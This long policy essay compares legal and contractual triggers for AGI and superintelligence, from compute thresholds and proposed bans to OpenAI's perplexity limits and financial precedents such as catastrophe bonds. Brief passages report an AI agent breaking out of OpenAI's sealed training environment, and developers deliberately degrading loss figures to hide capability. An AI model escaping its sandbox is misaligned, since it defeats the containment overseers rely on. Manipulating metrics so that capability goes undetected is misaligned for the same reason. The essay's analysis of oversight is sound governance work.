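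In April 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would have crossed each threshold by the end of 2028. Their 90% ranges were 103 to 306 models for the EU threshold and 45 to 148 for the American one. They also considered a moving threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which they forecast would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold fits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities much better than a fixed one, since that definition also depends on the best models of the day. But a company could then start a training run above the threshold and finish below it because a competitor had trained a larger model.

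### What the thresholds make clear

These laws have much clearer triggers than the AGI clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract. A company knows what to count, when it has to notify the Commission or publish a report, and which authority can fine it. Two honest engineers with the same training records would almost always agree on whether a model had passed 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but they might disagree completely about whether it was AGI.

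These laws set a clear threshold for the size of a training run. When OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, the remark did not change the company's duties under EU or California law, which do not depend on how it describes GPT-6 Astra. Companies therefore have much less incentive to declare AGI early or late, but their compliance with these laws is also no evidence either way about AGI.

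Vaguer questions arise after the compute threshold is applied. The Commission has to decide whether a provider's arguments are good enough, or whether a small model's impact is equivalent to a large one's. In California, a company has to decide for itself, at least at first, whether a catastrophic risk is foreseeable and material. People will argue about these standards, but the compute threshold at least determines who has to take part.

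How long a threshold stays useful depends on who can change it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when progress in algorithms or hardware makes that necessary, and the Commission can do so without a new law. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed this power and asked for yearly recommendations instead, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. This kept the decision with legislators, which is more democratic but slower. New York's regulator will be able to recommend changes each year from 2028. It can also make rules to implement the Act, but it probably can't use them to change a threshold set in the statute.

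California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider how early a developer can tell that a definition covers it, how simple the definition is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on timing and simplicity, but outsiders can check it only roughly. A test for AGI would probably do worse on all three criteria.

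## Definitions of AGI and superintelligence in US bills, treaty drafts and proposed limits

Members of Congress have been more willing than state legislators to write AGI and superintelligence into legislation. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A provision on AGI became law in December 2025, but it only directs Pentagon officials to study AGI. A bill to ban superintelligence would bind developers, but Congress has not passed it.

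### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", three characteristics:

- it can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives
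- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks"
- it may be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control

This is a much lower bar than Bostrom's, since an AI only has to match people at most mental tasks, not greatly exceed them at nearly all. The bill defines superintelligence as roughly AGI that can rewrite itself. The word "cognitive" excludes physical work such as plumbing, which the Charter definition leaves open, but "most" causes the same problem in both definitions. The wording on self-improvement is very loose, because an official would only have to find that an AI could "potentially" have an ability that "could plausibly" defeat oversight.

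The answer would have limited consequences, however. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy to help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", officials would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization", and Congress would then decide what to do. If the department warned of superintelligence too early, the main harm would be an unnecessary set of proposals.

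A developer's duties would instead depend on training compute. Anyone who trains a system with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. OpenAI was taking in about $55 million a day at the end of 2025, so the minimum fine would have been less than 2% of its revenue.

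The bill sets no pass mark. A company whose model did alarmingly badly in the tests would get a report describing the risks, but could still release the model if it had cooperated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, nevertheless called the bill "an exciting step" in its comment *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). MIRI argued that the government needs institutions that can follow a fast-changing field before it can govern it. This is a fair defence, since the bill would mainly produce information.

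But the programme might miss much of the information it is meant to collect. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Those models would be exempt. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

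The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The Pentagon's committee

The AGI provision that did become law is section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The members must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. When negotiators released the text, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the committee as "comprised of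 top brass".

The committee writes Pentagon policy for evaluating, governing and reducing the risks of advanced AI and AGI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. It can begin before anyone finds that AGI exists, and it can write policy for a new model even if officials disagree about whether the model is AGI, because the policy also covers advanced AI that falls short of AGI. Private developers gain no duties whether or not a model counts as AGI.

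According to Congress Docket, an earlier Senate bill, S. 2604, would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with a similar task, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The enacted version dropped AGI from the committee's name. This is probably an improvement for a planning body, since nobody can now argue that it has nothing to do until AGI is near.

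### A bill to ban superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, according to their summary. An AI would count as superintelligence if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

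Much of this wording also appears in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, including the phrase about AI that developers can easily modify. But Sanders and Casar's definition is looser, even though it triggers the heavier consequence. It replaces "most" with "a broad range" and does not require autonomy or self-improvement for a system that meets the cognitive performance test.

An AI that matches people in five of ten equally important areas of mental work falls outside the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, because five is not "most" of ten. The ban might cover it, because five areas as different as law, mathematics, translation, programming and medicine could easily be "a broad range". On that reading, the ban could cover chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use. The sponsors may want that, but a court would probably hesitate to find that Congress had outlawed a large existing industry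 with the words "a broad range".

The disempowerment test is closer to what people fear, but much harder to apply. Testers cannot let a model try to overthrow the government, so they would have to measure separate skills, such as hacking and persuasion, and estimate whether the combination would be enough. A developer might also learn too late that its system meets the definition, because a ban on development applies before there is a finished system to test.

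The ban would give OpenAI's executives a strong reason to deny that a system matched people across a broad range of work, whereas under the Microsoft contract they once stood to gain from declaring AGI early. A prosecutor could quote Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" against them.

Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set up a process for reviewing models. The pause is more workable than the ban because it would start without any finding about superintelligence. The regulator would probably make the first decision on whether a system falls under the ban, and the courts would hear any challenge.

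| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Defence act, section 1535 | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Superintelligence | AGI | Superintelligence |
| What the term sets off | A study and proposals | Military policy and a report | A ban |
| Who decides | Energy Department, then Congress | Senior Pentagon officials | Probably a new regulator, then courts |
| Does the term bind developers? | No, a compute test does | No | Yes |
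| Status | In committee | Law, with a report due in January 2027 | Not passed |

### Stopping before superintelligence exists

A law or treaty meant to prevent superintelligence can set a measurable limit well below it instead of defining when it arrives. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, limited uranium enrichment to 3.67% for fifteen years, far below the about 90% needed for a weapon. Inspectors only had to measure the enrichment level, not decide whether Iran had nearly built a bomb.

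MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement on AI in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Members would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. They would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

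An inspector enforcing the training limit would not need a theory of intelligence, only a record of how many chips a company ran and for how long. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, roughly 290 H100s would reach the limit in 100 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find clusters of a few hundred chips, which is hard.

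The limit also stops harmless models. DeepSeek-V3, which nobody thinks is superintelligent, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train in 2024, so the draft would have prohibited it. A government that signed would give up useful products for a wide safety margin. MIRI considers that worthwhile because it thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. A reader who thinks the danger is small or distant will find the limit far too strict.

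The margin would also shrink as algorithms improved. If they improved threefold a year, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^24 after about four years. If AI doubled the pace of that progress, they could do so in about two. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training, but the research restriction brings back some of the vagueness that the compute limit avoids. Officials would have to decide whether a paper on making training more efficient is a step towards superintelligence or ordinary engineering.

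Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute made this worry more pressing. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need much less compute than outsiders believed, more clusters are large enough. Vladimir_Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, and that the most powerful ones may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. That is right, but the smaller models are still strong enough to cause trouble for a treaty with a high limit. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, so it is less exposed to this problem.

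Governments have not adopted the draft, and MIRI's team acknowledged that the political will for it didn't exist. Under the draft, nobody would need to recognise superintelligence, but somebody would still have to decide when development could safely resume.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the AI companies themselves agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman made the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, building on a measure that the company's chief scientist had put forward on 22 November.

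According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. In September, an AI agent broke out of the sealed-off computer environment that OpenAI used for training. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company then paused work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". They argued that companies need shared rules so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind.

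*People must remain in control of the future* does not propose where to put the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a comment with the same title, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI suggested a number that companies could track. But a company can support the proposal as it stands without giving up anything.

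The number is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki, the chief scientist, makes the case for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that modern AI is mostly about harnessing one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that progress in prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. A company could therefore use perplexity to track general ability without guessing which skill will appear next.

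### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. To score it, a tester looks at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm, and averages over the text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Researchers also call this average the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both.

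Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four correct tokens in a text. Their product is 0.01, so the loss is −ln(0.01) ÷ 4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. This means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 3.2 equally likely options. A better model might assign the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a loss of about 0.80 and a perplexity of about 2.2.

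OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports the losses below from Pachocki's essay. The other columns follow from the formula, and the last gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token.

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
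| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | about 50% |

These small differences add up over a long text. Across 1,000 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 would give the real text a probability about 10^100 times higher than GPT-3.5 would.

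Pachocki wrote that he didn't know what the next abilities would be. He proposed that companies agree not to cross a first limit until they reach "a certain concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This could make a good trigger because it pairs a numerical limit that stops development with a milestone that lets it continue. The milestone is vaguer than the limit, since a company that wants to resume training might interpret "successor" loosely.

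OpenAI's figures also suggest that a limit could matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way OpenAI measured loss might have produced the sudden change, and OpenAI admitted that its sample is small, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz doubted Ord's explanation but didn't rule it out.

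The measure is a poor fit for the part of Altman and Brockman's proposal that would limit how far AI exceeds people, because a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't show how a model compares with people. Measuring human perplexity wouldn't help, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next token worse than even quite small language models. By that comparison, AI passed human ability years ago. Somebody would have to decide separately which loss corresponds to "too far beyond people", which would be as hard as defining superintelligence.

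### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate. He regards loss as an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

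| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, mostly through reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The pattern was similar but smaller at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

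This is strong evidence against using loss alone, and OpenAI's longer record supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz noticed that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. It would have worked better in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly again. A loss limit is most useful when progress comes from pretraining, and nobody knows whether that will be the main source of progress next year.

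Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game the number by changing their training, at almost no cost, so that loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). Two days earlier, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gave the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite even if it is otherwise highly capable.

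Auditors would notice a missing letter, but a developer could be subtler. It could spoil the model's predictions for one token in a hundred, giving the correct token a probability of 0.01% instead of 40%. This would raise loss by about 0.08, enough to move a model from a loss of 0.69, where Pachocki expects transformative abilities, back to 0.77. Larsen and his co-authors, who work at the AI Futures Project, think competent auditors could catch most of this by reading the training code and briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden ability. They concede that some cases would be unclear, such as when a company changes its training objective for reasons of its own.

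Two honest companies could also get different losses for equally good models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models give the same passage the same probability, with a total loss of 100, and one company counts 110 tokens and the other 140, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.71. The first model appears to be at the level of GPT-4 and the second close to Pachocki's danger zone. Each company also tests on its own code, so Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A third party could solve both problems fairly easily by scoring every model on the same hidden text and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

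Kaplan worried most that a limit would push companies that can't improve pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and can teach it to get them in ways its developers didn't intend. "That may be a more dangerous path," he wrote, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic is also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

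Larsen and colleagues share that last concern. If researchers keep finding better algorithms that they aren't allowed to use, the first company to break the limit, or to still be around when it ends, could jump ahead quickly, and so could anyone who stole the algorithms. They also think reinforcement learning may already be able to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit, because a delay is worth having even if some of the lost progress is made up later, and because companies that had agreed on one limit could add others.

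Whether that is right depends mainly on what companies would do with the effort they saved on pretraining. If most of it went into speeding up reinforcement learning, Kaplan's warning is serious. If they were already doing as much reinforcement learning as they could, a limit on pretraining would slow them down without making the rest of their work more dangerous. Companies have had strong commercial reasons to push reinforcement learning hard since o1, which suggests that the extra push would be modest, but they would still need another use for the chips they couldn't use for pretraining.

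### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep publishing loss and add measures of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, where they could check models that the public can't use. OpenAI named no outside verifier in its two essays.

The additions cover the gaps in the loss measure, but they are harder to determine precisely. A developer can make a model look weak on a capability test by testing it badly. METR's estimates of research acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which suggests that acceleration is hard to measure too. With four measures, the companies would also have to agree on what happens when only one is over the limit. If one breach is enough to stop development, a noisy measure could stop it by accident,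 but if all four must be over the limit, a company could avoid a stop by gaming just one.

A proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids most of these problems of definition. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. The parties would still have to agree on which models advance the frontier, but the date training ended is in the company's records. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November out of concern about AI improving itself.

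OpenAI had conceded part of Kaplan's case before he made it. In his essay, Pachocki listed the difficulty of comparing companies and progress outside pretraining as problems, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The two companies' positions are therefore closer than the headlines about their exchange suggested. On 5 December, 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) reported that Anthropic had talked to OpenAI about the pace of frontier development. Two days later, MIT Technology Review published an interview in which Pachocki said, "We must establish a stopping point."

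## Catastrophe bonds, credit swaps and prediction markets as comparisons

Takeover agreements, catastrophe bonds and credit default swaps depended on hard-to-define events long before OpenAI and Microsoft signed their contract. Courts and committees have ruled on enough cases to show where each approach goes wrong.

### Vague clauses in company takeovers

A company takeover can take months to complete, and the target may run into trouble in the meantime. Almost every large takeover agreement therefore lets the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" (MAC) in the target's business. The agreement rarely specifies how bad the change must be, although lawyers could easily write in a number, such as a 40% fall in annual profit, and accountants could check it cheaply.

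Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, explain why acquisition agreements usually don't use financial figures as triggers. Such figures are noisy. A healthy company can have a terrible year, and a company that has just lost its best product may still report good profits. Choi and Triantis also argue that the expense of litigating a vague clause can help both parties because it discourages weak claims.

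Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $5 billion for a company and would owe the seller $100 million for backing out without a material adverse change (MAC). If the buyer backs out, the seller has to decide whether to sue for the fee. Suing would cost it $40 million in legal bills and lost management time. If the business has collapsed, the seller has perhaps a 20% chance of winning, so a lawsuit would bring in $20 million on average and isn't worth the cost. If the buyer is using a minor setback as an excuse, the seller has an 80% chance, worth $80 million, and will sue, so a buyer who expects this won't try the excuse.

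This works only if the cost of suing is neither too low nor too high relative to the amount at stake. If a lawsuit cost $10 million, the seller would sue even when the business had collapsed. If it cost $90 million, the seller would never sue, and the buyer could back out on any pretext. Companies can adjust both numbers in the contract. They can set the fee, which was typically 2–4% of the price in the deals that Choi and Triantis discuss, and they can make disputes cheaper by choosing arbitration or limiting the evidence each side may demand.

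The AGI clause was far outside this range. Under the October 2025 terms, a finding of AGI at the end of 2026 would have saved OpenAI roughly $16 billion. If a legal battle cost each company $200 million, OpenAI would have gained on average from claiming AGI if its chance of winning was above 1.25%, and Microsoft would have gained from resisting at the same odds. The indirect risks were a stronger deterrent. In 2025 a lawsuit would have endangered OpenAI's restructuring and funding, which may be why its executives talked about declaring AGI but never did.

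The theory also assumes that a court is more likely to find a MAC when one has occurred. If judges or experts are no better than a coin toss at recognising AGI, a company with a bad claim has the same 50% chance of winning as a company with a good one, so the cost of a lawsuit won't deter bad claims more than good ones.

The first question in a more recent guide for drafters, Thomas's *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (2023), is whether the vague term would give the drafter's side "a material strategic advantage". If it would, Thomas recommends using it. He also recommends a vague term, sometimes with precise examples added, where a precise rule would contain mistakes or be easy to get round. That combination would have suited AGI fairly well. OpenAI and Microsoft could have kept the Charter definition and added a few examples of systems that would and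 wouldn't qualify, starting with a coding agent.

### Akorn v. Fresenius

Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have decided the leading material adverse change (MAC) cases. In 2001 the meat company Tyson Foods tried to back out of buying a competitor, IBP, whose quarterly earnings were down 64% from a year earlier. The judge ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. The court held that "a short-term hiccup in earnings should not suffice" because the change had to threaten the company's earning power over the longer term.

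By 2010, no Delaware judge had ever found that a material adverse change (MAC) had occurred, but buyers still used MAC clauses to renegotiate. In 2007 the investment firm Lone Star claimed a MAC at Accredited Home Lenders, a mortgage company it had agreed to buy. The two settled, and Lone Star paid $11.75 a share instead of $15.10, a discount of 22%. OpenAI's reported threat in 2025 to declare AGI was a similar tactic, since a clause can be useful in negotiations even if a court would probably never enforce it.

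Many deal lawyers came to believe that courts would never find a material adverse change (MAC), according to *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius* (Slack and Glasser, 2018). Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster found one in Akorn v. Fresenius on 1 October 2018. The German company Fresenius Kabi had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $4.75 billion (Mintz, 2018, *Delaware Court Finds "Material Adverse Effect" Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement*). Akorn's business declined sharply soon afterwards, and Fresenius discovered serious problems with the reliability of Akorn's laboratory data. When Fresenius pulled out, Akorn sued to force the sale.

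Laster held an expedited trial and ruled for Fresenius in a 246-page opinion. Bookout and Micheletti (2018), in *Analyzing Akorn*, list three grounds: Akorn had described its business inaccurately, broken its promises about how it would run the business before the sale, and suffered a MAC. Laster estimated that the data problems would cost about $900 million, or 21% of Akorn's value under the deal. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result two months later.

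The Akorn case shows that a judge can apply a very vague standard to a complicated business in about five months. But Laster had Akorn's quarterly accounts and could compare its decline with those in earlier cases. An AGI panel would have no earlier finding of AGI to compare with, and no accepted equivalent of profit.

Drafters of AGI clauses could more easily copy the exclusions in material adverse change (MAC) clauses. Lawyers have narrowed MAC clauses over the years by listing events that don't count, such as a recession or an industry-wide change, unless the event harms the target company disproportionately. An AGI clause could exclude physical work and any result that needed the help of a second model. Those exclusions would have settled two of the likely arguments about GPT-6 Astra in advance.

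### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of a rare disaster to investors. An insurer in Florida might raise $100 million from investors and pay them high interest for three years. If a severe hurricane strikes, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back.

A catastrophe bond that covers severe hurricanes has to define one. The simplest trigger for an insurer is its own losses, but investors then have to trust its accounts and trust it not to settle claims too generously. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares these bonds with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. It describes how opaque early contracts led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight between a reinsurer and its bondholders over a 2008 hurricane. Issuers then moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as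 the wind speed at a particular place.

Bonds that pay according to the insurer's own losses still make up much of the market, because an observable trigger can fail to track those losses. Jamaica had a $150 million bond whose payout depended on a storm's path and air pressure. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage there in July 2024, but its pressure wasn't low enough for the bond to pay anything. Hurricane Melissa, which was far stronger, triggered the full $150 million payout in October 2025. Instrument readings settled both cases quickly, but Jamaica had to pay for repairs after Beryl without the bond money.

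An AGI contract that depended on a benchmark score would carry the same risk. A developer could also influence the score by training a model on the kind of problem that the contract names, whereas nobody can control a hurricane's air pressure.

The Reuters column also mentions takeovers of biotechnology companies, in which the buyer often pays extra if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. This works well because the agency has to rule on the drug anyway, and neither company chooses the officials who decide. No public body certifies AGI, so OpenAI and Microsoft had to create a body to decide the matter just for their contract, which gave each of them a reason to worry about who would be on it.

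Storms also happen often enough for investors to put a price on them. If investors estimate from past records that a storm strong enough to wipe out a bond arrives once in 50 years, they expect to lose 2% of their money a year and can judge whether 7% interest is enough. If the trigger works badly, the two sides can change it for the next bond. AGI has no past arrivals from which to calculate the odds, and the two sides would not get a second arrival for which to write a better trigger.

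### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried to write an observable trigger for pandemics, which are harder to measure than storms. It set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had shown how slowly donors send money. In July 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged $105 million of insurance-linked swaps, which similarly shared the risk with insurance companies. Jim Yong Kim, the bank's president at the time, said that year that when Ebola struck, "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash" to send. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) contrasts this promise with the 386-page prospectus, which set conditions under which money would be released much more slowly.

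For a coronavirus, all of the following had to be true, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020):

- there were at least 250 cases
- at least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank
- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began
- more than 20% of the total cases were confirmed
- at least two countries had 20 or more deaths each
- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially

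China alone had 250 deaths by about the start of February 2020, and Iran and Italy each had more than 20 by the end of that month. The 12-week wait, counted from the first report to the World Health Organization, ended around 24 March. On 9 April the growth condition was apparently still delaying the payout, since the World Bank confirmed that the final criterion hadn't been met, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *World Bank confirms pandemic bond remains untriggered by Covid-19 pandemic*. A week later, AIR Worldwide, the company that did the calculations, reported that growth had first been fast enough on 31 March. It needed the extra time because the calculation used data from two consecutive weeks.

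AIR's report was dated 16 April, 36 days after the World Health Organization first called Covid-19 a pandemic. The payout was then simple to calculate. One class of bonds and swaps lost its full $150 million. The other class totalled $275 million, but only 16.67% of that, or $45.84 million, covered coronaviruses. Together they paid $195.84 million. The first $63.3 million arrived on 24 April, according to the World Bank, and the $132.5 million from bondholders was due on 15 May. A steering committee divided the money among 64 of the world's poorest countries.

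The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reported that aid specialists harshly criticised the delay. The bonds had already failed to pay during an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. The outbreak killed more than 2,000 people, but payment also required 20 deaths in a second country. The World Bank didn't renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

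Precision only partly explains why the bonds paid late, although critics usually blame it. A precise trigger could have paid out after the 50th case. The World Bank set slow conditions because investors wanted a low risk of losing their money, and a higher risk would have meant donors paying more than the $107.2 million they spent on premiums. The bank can also reasonably defend the timing, because the poorest countries had only 4,653 recorded cases, 0.62% of the world's total, when the last condition was met. But because the trigger was precise, no official could use common sense and release the money on 11 March, when there was obviously a pandemic.

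An AGI trigger that requires passing several tests would probably be late for the same reason. If a genuine AGI had a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it would have only a 59% chance of passing all five.

The delay matters less when the trigger only changes payments, because those can be corrected later. AIR dated the growth condition to 31 March even though it reported more than two weeks later, and an AGI panel could likewise backdate its finding to the model's release. If the panel took six months to confirm that the model was AGI, Microsoft could refund OpenAI's payments for those months, about $2 billion at the late-2025 rate. Backdating wouldn't help under a safety law, because safeguards added later can't prevent harm the model has already caused.

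### The committees that rule on defaults

A Determinations Committee, which rules on credit default swaps, is probably the closest existing thing to an AGI panel. These swaps are a kind of insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower has a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy or a missed payment. Many firms may hold swaps on the same borrower, so they need the same answer on whether a credit event has occurred. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee payment. O'Malia (2025) argues in *Strengthening DC Governance* that they couldn't handle the swaps at all without a shared answer. He runs ISDA, the trade association for the derivatives industry.

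The committees date from 2009, and each has up to ten banks that deal in swaps and five investment firms as voting members, according to ISDA (2024). DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight banks, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, and three investment firms, Citadel, Elliott and Pimco, on the European committee from 29 April 2026.

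A ruling needs an 80% supermajority. If all 11 firms vote, nine have to agree, so any three can block a decision. If a decision is blocked, the question goes to an external review by independent, senior market figures. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes how this happened with the Portuguese bank Novo Banco.

Minutes of a February 2026 meeting, published by the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2026), record the firms' concerns that external review is "expensive and adversarial" because it requires opposing sides and long submissions. Members discussed giving the reviewers a set of agreed facts instead. That would be useful for AGI clauses too. OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed on the test results first and asked the panel only whether those results amounted to AGI.

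The same minutes record members' worry about having to rule without seeing important loan documents, since the committees rely on public information and some of those documents are private. This problem would be worse for AGI, because most of the best evidence about a frontier model belongs to its developer. OpenAI could have shown a panel only its strongest results, unless the contract gave the panel a right to run its own tests.

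Members also have conflicts of interest, because a firm may own swaps that its vote makes valuable or worthless. The industry set up a separate governance committee in July 2025 to address this. The firms' representatives on it can't also sit on a Determinations Committee, and they must disclose conflicts and withdraw where appropriate, according to the law firm Ashurst. In June 2026 ISDA announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence would become the independent administrator. It also plans to hand the decisions to people who don't trade in the market, Mondo Visione reported.

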